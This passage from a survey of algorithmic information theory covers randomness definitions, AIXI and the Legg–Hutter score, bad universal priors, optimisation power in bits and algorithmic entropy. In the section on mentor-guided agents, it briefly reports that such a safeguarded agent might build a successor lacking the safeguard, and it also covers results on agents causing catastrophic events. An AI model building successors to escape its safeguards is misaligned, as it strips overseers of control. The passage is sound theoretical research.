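Porter's standard resembles Carnap's requirement that an explication be fruitful, but Carnap also required similarity to the old concept and, less importantly, simplicity. Similarity counts against Kurtz randomness and Schnorr randomness, the latter because it admits sequences that are not collectives in Church's sense. Simplicity favours Martin-Löf's definition too. It has a universal test, which Schnorr's lacks, and its compression version uses ordinary prefix complexity, whereas Schnorr's needs a special class of machines. The 2-random sequences also have a universal test, but listing it requires uncomputable information.

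The agreement between the definitions is a good reason to use Martin-Löf's unless a problem calls for another. It does not establish the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, because Carnap allowed a concept to have several explications, whereas the thesis requires a single one.

Delahaye defends the thesis but judges the Church–Turing thesis to be better supported on most points. The table follows his comparison except in the last row, which draws on Franklin and Porter:

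| | Computable functions | Martin-Löf random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases the definition gets right | Countable families, such as the polynomials | Uncountable families of nonrandom sequences, such as those made of the pairs 00 and 11 |
| Examples on the other side | Noncomputable functions are easy to construct | Random sequences are harder to construct |
| Earlier proposals | None had to be withdrawn | Several had to be withdrawn |
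| Agreeing definitions | Dozens | A few |
| Technical changes to the definition | Usually give the same class | Often give a different class |

Delahaye was more optimistic about the last row, partly because Chaitin's apparently stricter condition, that K(x_n) − n tends to infinity, defines the same set of random sequences. But much of the later research that Franklin and Porter survey concerns changes to the definition that do alter which sequences count as random. By contrast, giving a Turing machine more tapes or a larger alphabet never lets it compute a new function.

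We can also settle disputes over the definition of computability in a way that we can't for randomness. If someone proposes a narrower class, such as the primitive recursive functions, we can give a function outside that class and calculate its values. Someone who proposes a wider class has to give a method for calculating a function that no Turing machine computes, and nobody has done so.

Such a demonstration would not have persuaded Schnorr. If shown a sequence that is Schnorr random but not Martin-Löf random, he could reply that computable methods cannot reveal its failure of a Martin-Löf test. The two sides would agree on every mathematical fact about the sequence and still disagree about whether to call it random. Rival definitions of randomness have survived for this reason, although no rival to the computable functions has.

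### Confluence and the choice of machine

Confluence can be useful even if no single informal concept underlies the definitions. Chen distinguishes two practical uses that philosophers have sometimes confused. The first, which he calls Rigor Assurance, is that a mathematician can describe an algorithm in ordinary words, or move between the languages of different fields, and trust that a formal proof is available. The equivalence theorems for randomness allow the same freedom. Chaitin's proof that Ω is random uses only program length, but the Levin–Schnorr theorem then implies that the digits of Ω pass every Martin-Löf test, so the proportion of ones tends to 1/2.

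The second use is Coding Invariance, the assurance that a result does not come from the way someone chose to write the objects down. Chen takes an example from Udi Boker and Nachum Dershowitz. Deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once is famously hard. It becomes easy if the description of each network lists the points in the order of such a route whenever there is one, because whoever wrote the description has already searched for the route and a computer need only check the list. A universal machine that prints the coin-flip string from a one-bit program is a similar case, since its designer has built the string into the machine.

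Chen leaves randomness to a planned second part, but his distinction applies to the choice of universal machine. For infinite sequences, Coding Invariance is a theorem that holds even for machines with a string built in. The invariance in complexity theory is weaker, because whether a computer can solve a problem in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length is independent of the type of computer only if we exclude types that are not "reasonable".

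The complexity of a single finite string still depends on the choice of universal machine, and the agreement between tests, betting and compression cannot remove that dependence. Two universal tests can differ on finite strings by a constant number of levels, and two optimal betting strategies by a constant factor, so using tests or bets instead of programs only replaces one arbitrary constant with another.

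Kleene listed the stability of a definition under changes of detail as a separate and weaker kind of evidence for Church's thesis. Such evidence is even weaker in the case of randomness, because the class of 2-random sequences does not depend on the machine either. Coding Invariance provides a guarantee for theorems about infinite sequences, but not for definitions that use the complexity of particular finite objects. Each of those definitions needs its own argument that changing the machine would not change its results.

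## 2000 to 2026: intelligence as success across simple environments

Solomonoff's predictor has no effect on the data it receives. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to AIXI, an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. In 2007 he and Shane Legg used the same weights, which favor simpler environments, to define intelligence as a number. Changing the universal machine adds at most a bounded amount to a predictor's total loss, but it can reverse the ranking of two agents, and an agent built on a badly chosen machine may perform poorly forever.

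### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

At each step, an agent chooses an action from a finite set, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of the interaction, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1.

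Hutter gave each environment μ that a machine can simulate the prior weight 2^-K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes's rule as it observes more and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the weighted average. No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, for much the same reasons that no algorithm can compute K.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

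Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They justified the weights by Occam's razor, which intelligence tests already reward. A test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI scores highest because it maximises this weighted average.

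### A ranking that reverses

Suppose that an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, and that each successful press pays 1/10. There are three environments:

- Left pays for every press of the left button.
- Right pays for every press of the right button.
- Trap pays for every press of the left button until the agent presses the right one, and then never pays again.

One agent, the stayer, always presses left. Another, the learner, presses left, then right, and then keeps pressing whichever button gave a reward. The table gives the agents' total rewards and invented complexities for the environments on a universal machine U. The machine V simulates Trap when its program is 0. When its program begins with 1, V runs the rest of the program on U.

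| Environment | Stayer's reward | Learner's reward | Bits on U | Bits on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Trap | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |

On U the stayer scores 1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.14, and the learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.9/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.23. On V the stayer scores 1/16 + 1/2, or about 0.56, and the learner scores about 0.16.

The learner still scores lower than the other agent on V when every other computable environment is added. All programs for those environments begin with 1, so by Kraft's inequality the environments other than Trap have a total weight of at most 1/2. Both agents start by pressing left, so the learner can lead by at most 0.9 in any environment, and in Left it trails. Its total weighted gain outside Trap is therefore less than 0.45, which does not make up for its weighted loss of exactly 0.45 in Trap.

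The difference between two agents' scores has positive and negative terms, so which agent scores higher can depend on the machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if one chose among simple machines.

### Leike and Hutter's bad priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of universal machine can have as large an effect as possible, even for AIXI. In one construction, an agent lives for m steps and has two actions. The machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program and swaps the two actions at every step whose bit is 1. The prior gives all 2^m patterns of swaps the same weight, so both actions always have the same expected consequences. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

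Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as always pressing left. Let ξ be the usual weighted average of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. For a small number ε, the dogmatic prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This still gives every environment a positive weight, so it counts as a universal prior. But as long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent keeps assigning ν a probability of 1/1.01, about 99 percent. It expects at most 0.01/1.01 from departing from π, so it will keep following π while it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. An agent that expects 2 percent of the maximum reward from pressing the left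 button will never try the right one, even if the right one would give the maximum.

By making ε small enough, Leike and Hutter could bring AIXI's expected reward as close as they liked to that of any chosen computable policy, in every environment at once. This has three consequences for the Legg–Hutter score:

- If we fix the machine that defines the score and change the one AIXI uses, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, that of an agent trying to earn as little as it can.
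- If we fix AIXI and change the machine that defines the score, AIXI can score at most ε while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε. The new machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that pays nothing after AIXI's first action and the maximum after any other.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest score on some machine.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter showed that it also holds for every other policy. For example, the learner and the stayer first differ at the second press. The stayer does better in an environment that gives the maximum reward forever if the second press is left and no reward if it is right, so the learner does not beat it in this sense.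 The same construction works for any two policies that ever behave differently, because a program needs only the history up to that point and one action to define the environment.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still bases a formal definition of intelligence on AIXI, and claims only that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior. That is true, but an agent that does nothing can also come arbitrarily close to the maximum expected reward if the prior is chosen to suit it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard but warns that a bad prior can stop it from ever learning to act optimally.

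### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

The dogmatic prior barely harms prediction. Whatever the agent does, ξ′ assigns the resulting observations at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ assigns them. With ε = 0.01, the total log loss of ξ′ exceeds that of ξ by less than eight bits, however much data arrives. Solomonoff's error bound still applies, and AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following.

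The agent's error lies in its beliefs about actions it never takes. A predictor that expects a 1 sees the next bit anyway, and if the bit is 0, it gives less weight to the hypothesis that predicted the 1. An agent that expects disaster from the right button never presses it, so it never finds out that the disaster does not happen.

This can happen even when the agent's task is prediction. Leike and Hutter consider an environment that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, however, it succeeds at this task, because possible future penalties do not affect its choices.

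Laurent Orseau had already shown in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal, and attributed this to agents being active while predictors are passive. Leike and Hutter add that AIXI values future rewards less than present ones, so it has to start exploiting what it believes before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

### Restricting the machines

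Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine. Legg and Joel Veness tried something similar in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), testing agents on random programs for one small machine based on the language Brainfuck. Minor changes to the machine did not qualitatively change the results. They conceded that this was a single data point, but took some comfort in the fact that it was the first machine they had tried.

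Their experiment is evidence that an ordinary small machine can give sensible rankings, but it does not show how to recognise one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that environments of complexity up to 100 determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. If so, the score depends heavily on which environments have low complexity on the chosen machine.

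Requiring short interpreters does not exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculated that the machine defining this prior can run the programs of the original machine U after a prefix of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. For U to run that machine's programs, the prefix has to describe U, ε and the policy, which can be very short, such as "always press left". Differences of hundreds of bits hardly affect the complexity of a novel, but here two short prefixes determine whether an agent ever explores.

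Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the universal machines and shows that, if that prior includes all of them, the resulting priors over data form the same class as before.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, measure a program's length from an "information vantage point" instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. This vantage point consists of a universal machine and all the data the predictor already has. From the vantage point of someone with a copy of *Hamlet*, the title is enough to specify the whole text. They prove that, up to a constant that depends on the machine, another predictor can outperform Solomonoff's method from this vantage point only to the extent that the other predictor's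 code contains further information about the data.

This is a good answer for prediction, because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a question about what information is available. But the theorem compares predictors on the same data, whereas two agents that act differently will see different data. The theorem also holds only up to a constant, and a constant of less than eight bits is enough for the dogmatic prior.

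### Forcing the agent to explore

Another reply keeps the prior and changes how the agent acts. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its policy's expected reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, but several other agents have some form of this property whatever universal prior they start from.

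Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, this agent picks an environment other than ν about one time in a hundred. Eventually it picks one in which the right button is worth pressing, presses it, and receives a reward that is impossible under ν. They proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero.

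The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more. Its gap tends to zero with probability one if it plans only a bounded distance ahead. Kim and Lee (2026) describe a simpler agent, AIQI, in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI predicts its future rewards without modelling the environment and takes random actions at a fixed rate. They proved that, with suitable settings, its gap eventually stays below any chosen ε if its hypotheses include the truth about its rewards. No deterministic policy can achieve this for ε below 1/4, so some randomness is necessary.

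In these theorems the machine affects how long learning takes but not whether it happens. The drawback is that an agent can satisfy the definition while in a terrible position. Suppose an agent takes a random action 1 percent of the time in a version of Trap with no limit on presses. The probability that it has not pressed the right button after 1,000 steps is at most 0.995^1000, about 0.7 percent. After it presses that button, no action earns anything, so every action is optimal and the agent satisfies the definition.

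In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that this problem is general. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability one, an agent whose gap tends to zero in every computable environment eventually causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

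### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid some of this danger if somebody else chooses its exploratory actions. In a LessWrong forum thread on Leike and Hutter's result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter argued that no prior is the correct one and that an operator should override the agent's actions during an initial learning phase. If a single forced press of the right button earned a reward, that would refute ν. But the learning phase would not refute a prior that predicts disaster only for departures after the phase ends.

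In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give an agent a mentor that is always available. The agent usually acts like AIXI, but its prior allows for a very large loss, −L, that never occurs in the true environment. It hands control to the mentor at random times, less and less often, and whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. The handover counters dogmatic priors because the mentor's actions don't depend on the agent's beliefs.

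Their performance guarantee resembles the one for prediction. Over T steps, the expected sum of the agent's squared shortfalls relative to its best mentor grows roughly like T^(2/3), so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. The choice of universal machine affects this bound only through ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment, so a bad choice slows learning but does not prevent it.

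The drawback is that the agent is now measured against the mentor instead of the best possible policy. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E, such as a catastrophe that no mentor would cause, if the penalty L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C. The complexity is again in an exponent, so a machine on which the catastrophe takes 100 more bits to describe requires a penalty 2^100 times as large. The same caution stops the agent from trying harmless new things, and Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

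### Narrowing the class of environments

Bad priors do less harm if every mistake is reversible. Leike and Hutter note that an agent like AIXI becomes optimal in the limit if it looks far enough ahead and considers only ergodic Markov decision processes. In such an environment the agent can observe the current state, which is all that matters for the future, and can get from any state to any other. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues similarly need to assume that their agent can recover from its mistakes to prove that the total reward it loses through ignorance grows more slowly than the number of steps.

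Cohen and colleagues object that this assumes there is no danger, since danger consists of mistakes that the agent cannot undo. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise may do only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed as if it could recover from every mistake may fail completely the first time it cannot.

Even without irreversible mistakes, the Legg–Hutter score depends on the machine. If we remove Trap from the example, the learner beats the stayer only when Right has more than a ninth of the weight of Left. On a machine where Left is four bits simpler than Right, Right has only a sixteenth of Left's weight, so the stayer wins again. With a million presses instead of ten, Left would have to be about 20 bits simpler for the stayer to win. More presses make the ranking harder to reverse, but for any fixed number of presses, the stayer still scores higher on some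 universal machine.

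## 2008 to 2026: optimisation measured in bits

The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's success over every computable environment. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a measure based instead on how unlikely a single outcome would have been without the agent, and expressed it in bits. Later writers connected such bits with code lengths and with the entropy of physical systems, where the choice of universal machine can matter far less.

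### The share of outcomes at least as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines optimisation power using a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a base measure, which gives each set of outcomes a probability. Let q be the probability, under the base measure, of an outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimisation power is −log₂ q bits.

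Suppose an agent wants as many of ten switches as possible to be on, and all 1,024 settings are equally likely. If all ten end up on, no other setting is as good, so q is 1/1,024 and the agent scores 10 bits. If nine are on, 11 settings are at least as good, and the score is 6.5 bits. If five are on, 638 settings are at least as good, and the score is 0.7 bits.

The score depends on how small the target is, regardless of the effort needed to hit it. Commenters on the post gave the example of an AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads. It scores about 1 bit even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure. Somebody who learns the password to an enormous bank account gains optimisation power without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky also distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimisation across many domains.

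### Changing the base measure

Now suppose that springs push the switches one way or the other, and that a second agent wants exactly the setting 1001001101, the first ten bits of the coin-flip string. Both agents get what they want. The table gives their scores in bits for three base measures:

| Probability that each switch is on without the agent | All ten on | 1001001101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
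| 0.9 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 33.2 | 17.4 |

Which agent scores higher depends on the base measure, much as whether a thousand zeros are simpler than a thousand coin tosses depends on the universal machine. The dependence is worse here because no invariance theorem limits how much scores can differ between two base measures.

Yudkowsky intended the measure to describe what would happen without any optimisation. For switches with springs, we can find this out by leaving them alone. It is less clear what a chess game looks like without optimisation. We could compare a player's moves with random ones or with those of an average club member. Yudkowsky noted that people tend to use their own abilities as the baseline, so they give little credit for solutions they find obvious.

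One commenter suggested using the Solomonoff prior of a "simple" reference machine as a general base measure. If only one outcome satisfies the agent, the agent's score is then close to the complexity of that outcome, so the score can differ between machines by up to about the machine constant. An agent that wanted the sequence of a thousand coin tosses from the earlier example would score about 1,000 bits on one machine and at most 1 bit on the other.

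The suggestion would help with another commenter's puzzle. Only two strings of ten million bits have all their bits alike, so producing one of them scores 9,999,999 bits if all strings are equally probable. Producing a string that is an MP3 file of a pleasant song seems much harder but scores less, because there are far more such strings. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because we can immediately think of a short program for it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a tester would find it harder than the second. Under the Solomonoff prior of an ordinary machine, strings with short programs are already probable, so the first task would score very little.

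A high score is not always evidence that something was optimising. If every optimiser we might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Any result of thirty coin flips is also the best possible one for a mind that wanted exactly that result. Yudkowsky answered that we should posit such a mind only if describing its aims and power shortens our description of events as a whole. Description length thus helps us infer what a system aims at, which is a separate problem from scoring its success.

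### Utility as code length

Unlike an ordering of outcomes, a utility function u measures how much better one outcome is than another, by giving each outcome x a number. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) showed that, for agents with such a function, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length in a suitable code.

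The code comes from a probability distribution. If an outcome has probability p, an ideal code describes it in −log₂ p bits. Wentworth's distribution, with powers of 2 in place of his powers of e, is

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then has log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, so outcomes with higher utility have shorter descriptions.

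Wentworth's example is building a house. With α = 1 and some invented utilities, the code is as follows:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| House without a roof | 2 | 1/4 | 10 |
| Stacked lumber | 1 | 1/8 | 110 |
| Scattered lumber | 1 | 1/8 | 111 |

The length is always 4 minus the utility, so the plan with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description.

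The expected length is the sum of the entropy of the plan's outcome and the divergence of the outcome distribution from P. Suppose one plan leads to a finished house or to stacked lumber with equal probability, while another certainly leads to a house without a roof. Both have an expected length of 2 bits, but the first plan has 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of divergence, while the second has 2 bits of divergence and no entropy. If the agent cannot change the entropy, it can reduce the expected length only by reducing the divergence, which Wentworth describes as making the world look like a particular model.

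This model already contains the agent's preferences. An agent that wanted its lumber scattered would use a code with a short codeword for scattered lumber. When a commenter asked about someone who wants as many pigeonholes in a wall as possible, Wentworth replied that the code should give smooth walls even longer descriptions. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that agents make the world simpler in Kolmogorov's sense. The preferences also don't fix the number of bits. Doubling α raises the difference between stacked lumber and a finished house from 2 bits to 4 but doesn't change the agent's choices.

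Another commenter objected that the number of bits need not reflect how hard a target is to reach. Ten heavy rocks can fill the bottom row or the top row of a wall of pigeonholes, and both targets are equally small, but filling the top row takes more work. Wentworth answered that energy used to lift rocks is no longer available for other purposes, so a full description has to include the rest of the world. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun had already built into their theory the resources an agent uses to find a good action, treating them as information costs.

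### The entropy of a single physical state

Yudkowsky had also linked his measure to physics, using the example of a switch in an unknown position that will decide whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, so by the second law of thermodynamics at least one bit of entropy must appear elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. We count this as optimisation because we care about the switch's position and not about the photon.

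Physicists usually define entropy for a set of states or for a probability distribution. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a description, such as a temperature and a pressure. Shannon's entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability over a distribution. Neither definition gives an entropy to one exact state unless someone chooses a description or a distribution.

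In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed that the entropy of a state is its Kolmogorov complexity, arguing that Shannon entropy does not determine how much work can be obtained. Ebtekar and colleagues describe his example of a computer memory whose contents we know exactly, so that its Shannon entropy is zero. If the memory holds the first trillion digits of π, a device with a short program can clear it and use the blank memory to turn heat into work. If the contents have no pattern, no short program can do this.

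Péter Gács refined the definition by dividing the possible states of a system into cells. If x is a cell and v(x) is its volume in a suitable unit, its algorithmic entropy is

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ v(x).

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the cell, and the second measures the cell's volume. Large cells, each with a given temperature, pressure and so on, can be described in only a few thousand bits, so the second term dominates and S is almost exactly Boltzmann's entropy. For tiny cells of equal volume, we can choose the unit of volume so that the second term is zero, and S is then the complexity K.

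In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) proved a second law for this quantity. They assume that the sequence of cells is a Markov process and that the laws of physics have a short description. Then the probability that S falls between two given times by more than k bits, plus the complexity of the elapsed time and a constant, is less than 2^-k. If time is measured in units of the Planck time, the complexity of any duration up to the age of the universe is at most about 219 bits, plus a constant.

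They compare their entropy with Shannon's using a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot can then do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of its actual state determines which. Shannon's entropy averages over both possibilities, which suggests that the robot can do half a charge's worth.

S is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Hutter argue that it must be for a second law to hold for individual states. If an algorithm could certify that particular states have high entropy, a short program could search for such a state and print it. A device running the same program could erase the state reversibly, and its supposedly high entropy would fall to almost zero.

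### Three ways to lower the entropy of a part

An agent that brings many different starting states to one target state lowers the entropy of what it optimises. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow this for the world as a whole. In 2025, Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, described the three ways an agent can still do this to part of the world. Suppose that part is a row of 1,000 switches set in no pattern, and the agent wants them all off.

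- **Expelling heat.** The agent resets every switch and the lost information ends up in the surroundings. By a principle of Rolf Landauer's, erasing 1,000 bits at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-18 joules of heat.
- **Recording in memory.** An agent with 1,000 blank bits of memory exchanges their contents with the switches. The switches are now off, and the agent's memory holds their old positions.
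- **Using shared information.** If the agent already has a copy of the positions, it flips each switch that its copy shows as on. Its memory stays as it was, and no heat is necessary.

The last method leaves the total entropy unchanged. Two copies of the same 1,000 bits have a joint complexity of about 1,000 bits, since a program for one copy can print it twice. The single copy the agent still holds afterwards also has a complexity of about 1,000 bits.

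James Clerk Maxwell's demon combines these steps. It watches the molecules of a gas in a container and opens a small door at the right moments, until all the molecules are on one side. The demon first copies information about the molecules into its memory and then uses the copy to lower their entropy. It cannot repeat this forever, because its memory fills up and clearing it releases heat.

If a short program can compute the positions of the switches, all three methods use fewer bits. The agent can compress the record before storing it, or compute the positions instead of observing them. It can also compress the information it would otherwise expel as heat, if it does so before that information mixes with the surroundings. The complexity of the switches is therefore both the least memory needed to record their positions and the least knowledge needed to clear them.

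### Is the capacity to optimise objective?

Daniel C concludes that, under algorithmic entropy, the capacity to optimise is an objective property of a physical state. A demon with a 1,000-bit memory that already holds 400 patternless bits can record about 600 more, regardless of what anyone believes about the memory's contents. An observer who learns those 400 bits can help the demon clear them, but only because the observer's brain now holds a physical copy.

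This removes the observer's beliefs from the definition but makes it depend on a universal machine. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that the choice of machine makes a negligible difference on the scale of ordinary physics. An entropy of one joule per kelvin, roughly that of an eighth of a litre of air, is about 10^23 bits. A machine constant of 5,000 bits changes this by one part in 2 × 10^19. Even if the interpreters between two machines took up 12 gigabytes, far more than any practical interpreter Ebtekar and Hutter know of, the two entropy values would agree to within one part in a trillion.

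A choice among 300 equally likely options carries only 8.2 bits of information, and a constant of 5,000 bits is about 600 times as large. The physical argument does not help here, because the choice of machine can still determine which option has the shortest description.

Whether the choice of machine matters depends on the size of the reduction, not on the total entropy of the system. A change in complexity can differ between two machines by up to twice the machine constant, here 10,000 bits. When the demon moves the air into one half of its container, the entropy falls by one bit per molecule, or about 3 × 10^21 bits, so the difference between reasonable machines is negligible. When an agent sets a single switch in the same container, the change is only one bit, far smaller than the possible difference between machines. Daniel C's claim therefore holds for gases, heat and large memories,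 but not for most decisions.

Ebtekar and Hutter hope to restrict the machines further. They imagine a computer with a microscopic control head, too small to store a long hidden string, so that the laws of nature would determine which strings are simple. This is better than measuring a machine's size in its own language, because physical size does not depend on a language. A device that swapped a thousand zeros for a thousand coin tosses would have to store the tosses somewhere, so Müller's argument from renaming might not apply. But Ebtekar and Hutter have not yet made their argument rigorous, and small machines could still differ by more than 8.2 bits, the information needed to choose among 300 options.

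Even for a gas, the objective quantity is a capacity that an agent may be unable to use, because the short program that would clear a memory might take longer to find or run than the universe will last. Entropy also doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether some other mind might see the saved world as the accident and the photon as the goal. The two minds would score the outcome differently even though the amount of entropy moved was the same.

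### Why the best solutions tend to be simple

The target of an optimiser often has a short description itself. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, consider a finite set X of candidates of size n, such as all strings of n bits, and a computable function f that scores them. A program can list the candidates, score each one, sort them from best to worst, and print the one with rank r. The complexity of that candidate, given n, is therefore at most

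K(X | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + a constant,

where K(X | n) is the length of the shortest program that lists X when n is available as input, and the other terms are similar.

The best candidate has rank 1, which takes almost no bits to describe, so it is simple if the set and the scoring function are simple. The worst candidate is then simple too, because its rank is the size of the set. For example, if f counts the ones in a string, the best string is all ones and the worst is all zeros. Most ranks in between take about n bits to describe, so the bound allows most other candidates to be complex.

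Both conditions on the problem matter. Suppose 100 people must be assigned to 100 jobs, and a table gives a random score for each pairing. The table has 10,000 entries, so the scoring function is complex, and a typical best assignment takes about 525 bits to describe. But a complex problem can have a simple solution if most of its details don't affect which candidate is best. For example, suppose the score is a sum over pairs of switches, where each pair adds some positive amount if both are on and nothing otherwise. Turning every switch on is then best, whatever the amounts are.

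A simple solution in this sense may not look simple. If f scores strings by their closeness to the first n binary digits of π, the best string looks patternless but has a short program. Dingle and Hutter think this is uncommon in physics, because typical physical scoring functions are unlikely to contain a universal machine that could generate such strings.

Dingle and Hutter also propose searching for the best candidate by drawing strings with probability about 2^-K instead of uniformly. For strings of 100 bits, uniform drawing takes about 10^30 attempts on average. If the best string has complexity 20, their method takes about a million. If the best string is complex, their method is slower than uniform drawing by at most a constant factor. But a machine constant of 100 bits can make this factor as large as 2^100, which would cancel the advantage. The method is also uncomputable, and these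 attempt counts exclude the work of producing each draw. Dingle and Hutter warn that for small objects the constants may hide the effects they describe.

Their bound reveals a drawback of using the Solomonoff prior as the base measure for optimisation power. A perfect chess strategy is the best solution to a simple problem, since a short program could find one by examining every possible game. On an ordinary machine the prior would therefore make perfect play fairly probable, and an agent that achieved it would score few bits, because the prior does not account for the enormous computation that makes chess hard.

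## 2017 to 2026: goals inferred by simplicity

Yudkowsky's measure requires a preference ordering to score an outcome. If we can observe a system's behaviour but don't know its goal, we have to infer the ordering. One proposal is to look for the shortest good account of the behaviour. On this view, a system has the goal G if "it pursues G" describes its behaviour more briefly than an account of its mechanism would. The proposal builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it.

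In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain its parabolic path, so Newton's laws are a better explanation. For a thermostat, "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that proposed moves for the go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" takes six words. *Goals and short descriptions* adds that naming a goal, such as getting out of mazes, describes an agent's behaviour in every maze, however large.

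Any behaviour maximises some reward, namely the one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system did and 0 to anything else. A preference for short accounts has to exclude such rewards. It fails to do so if we also have to infer how competently the system pursues its goal, even though such a reward contains a full record of the behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

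Suppose that a woman who is offered cake or fruit takes the cake. Here are four pairs that fit her choice, with invented description lengths on three universal machines:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Bits on U | Bits on V | Bits on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: take cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Greedy: take the higher reward | 1 | 0 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
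| Perverse: take the lower reward | −1 | 0 | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| Sweet tooth: add 2 for anything sweet, then take the higher total | 0 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

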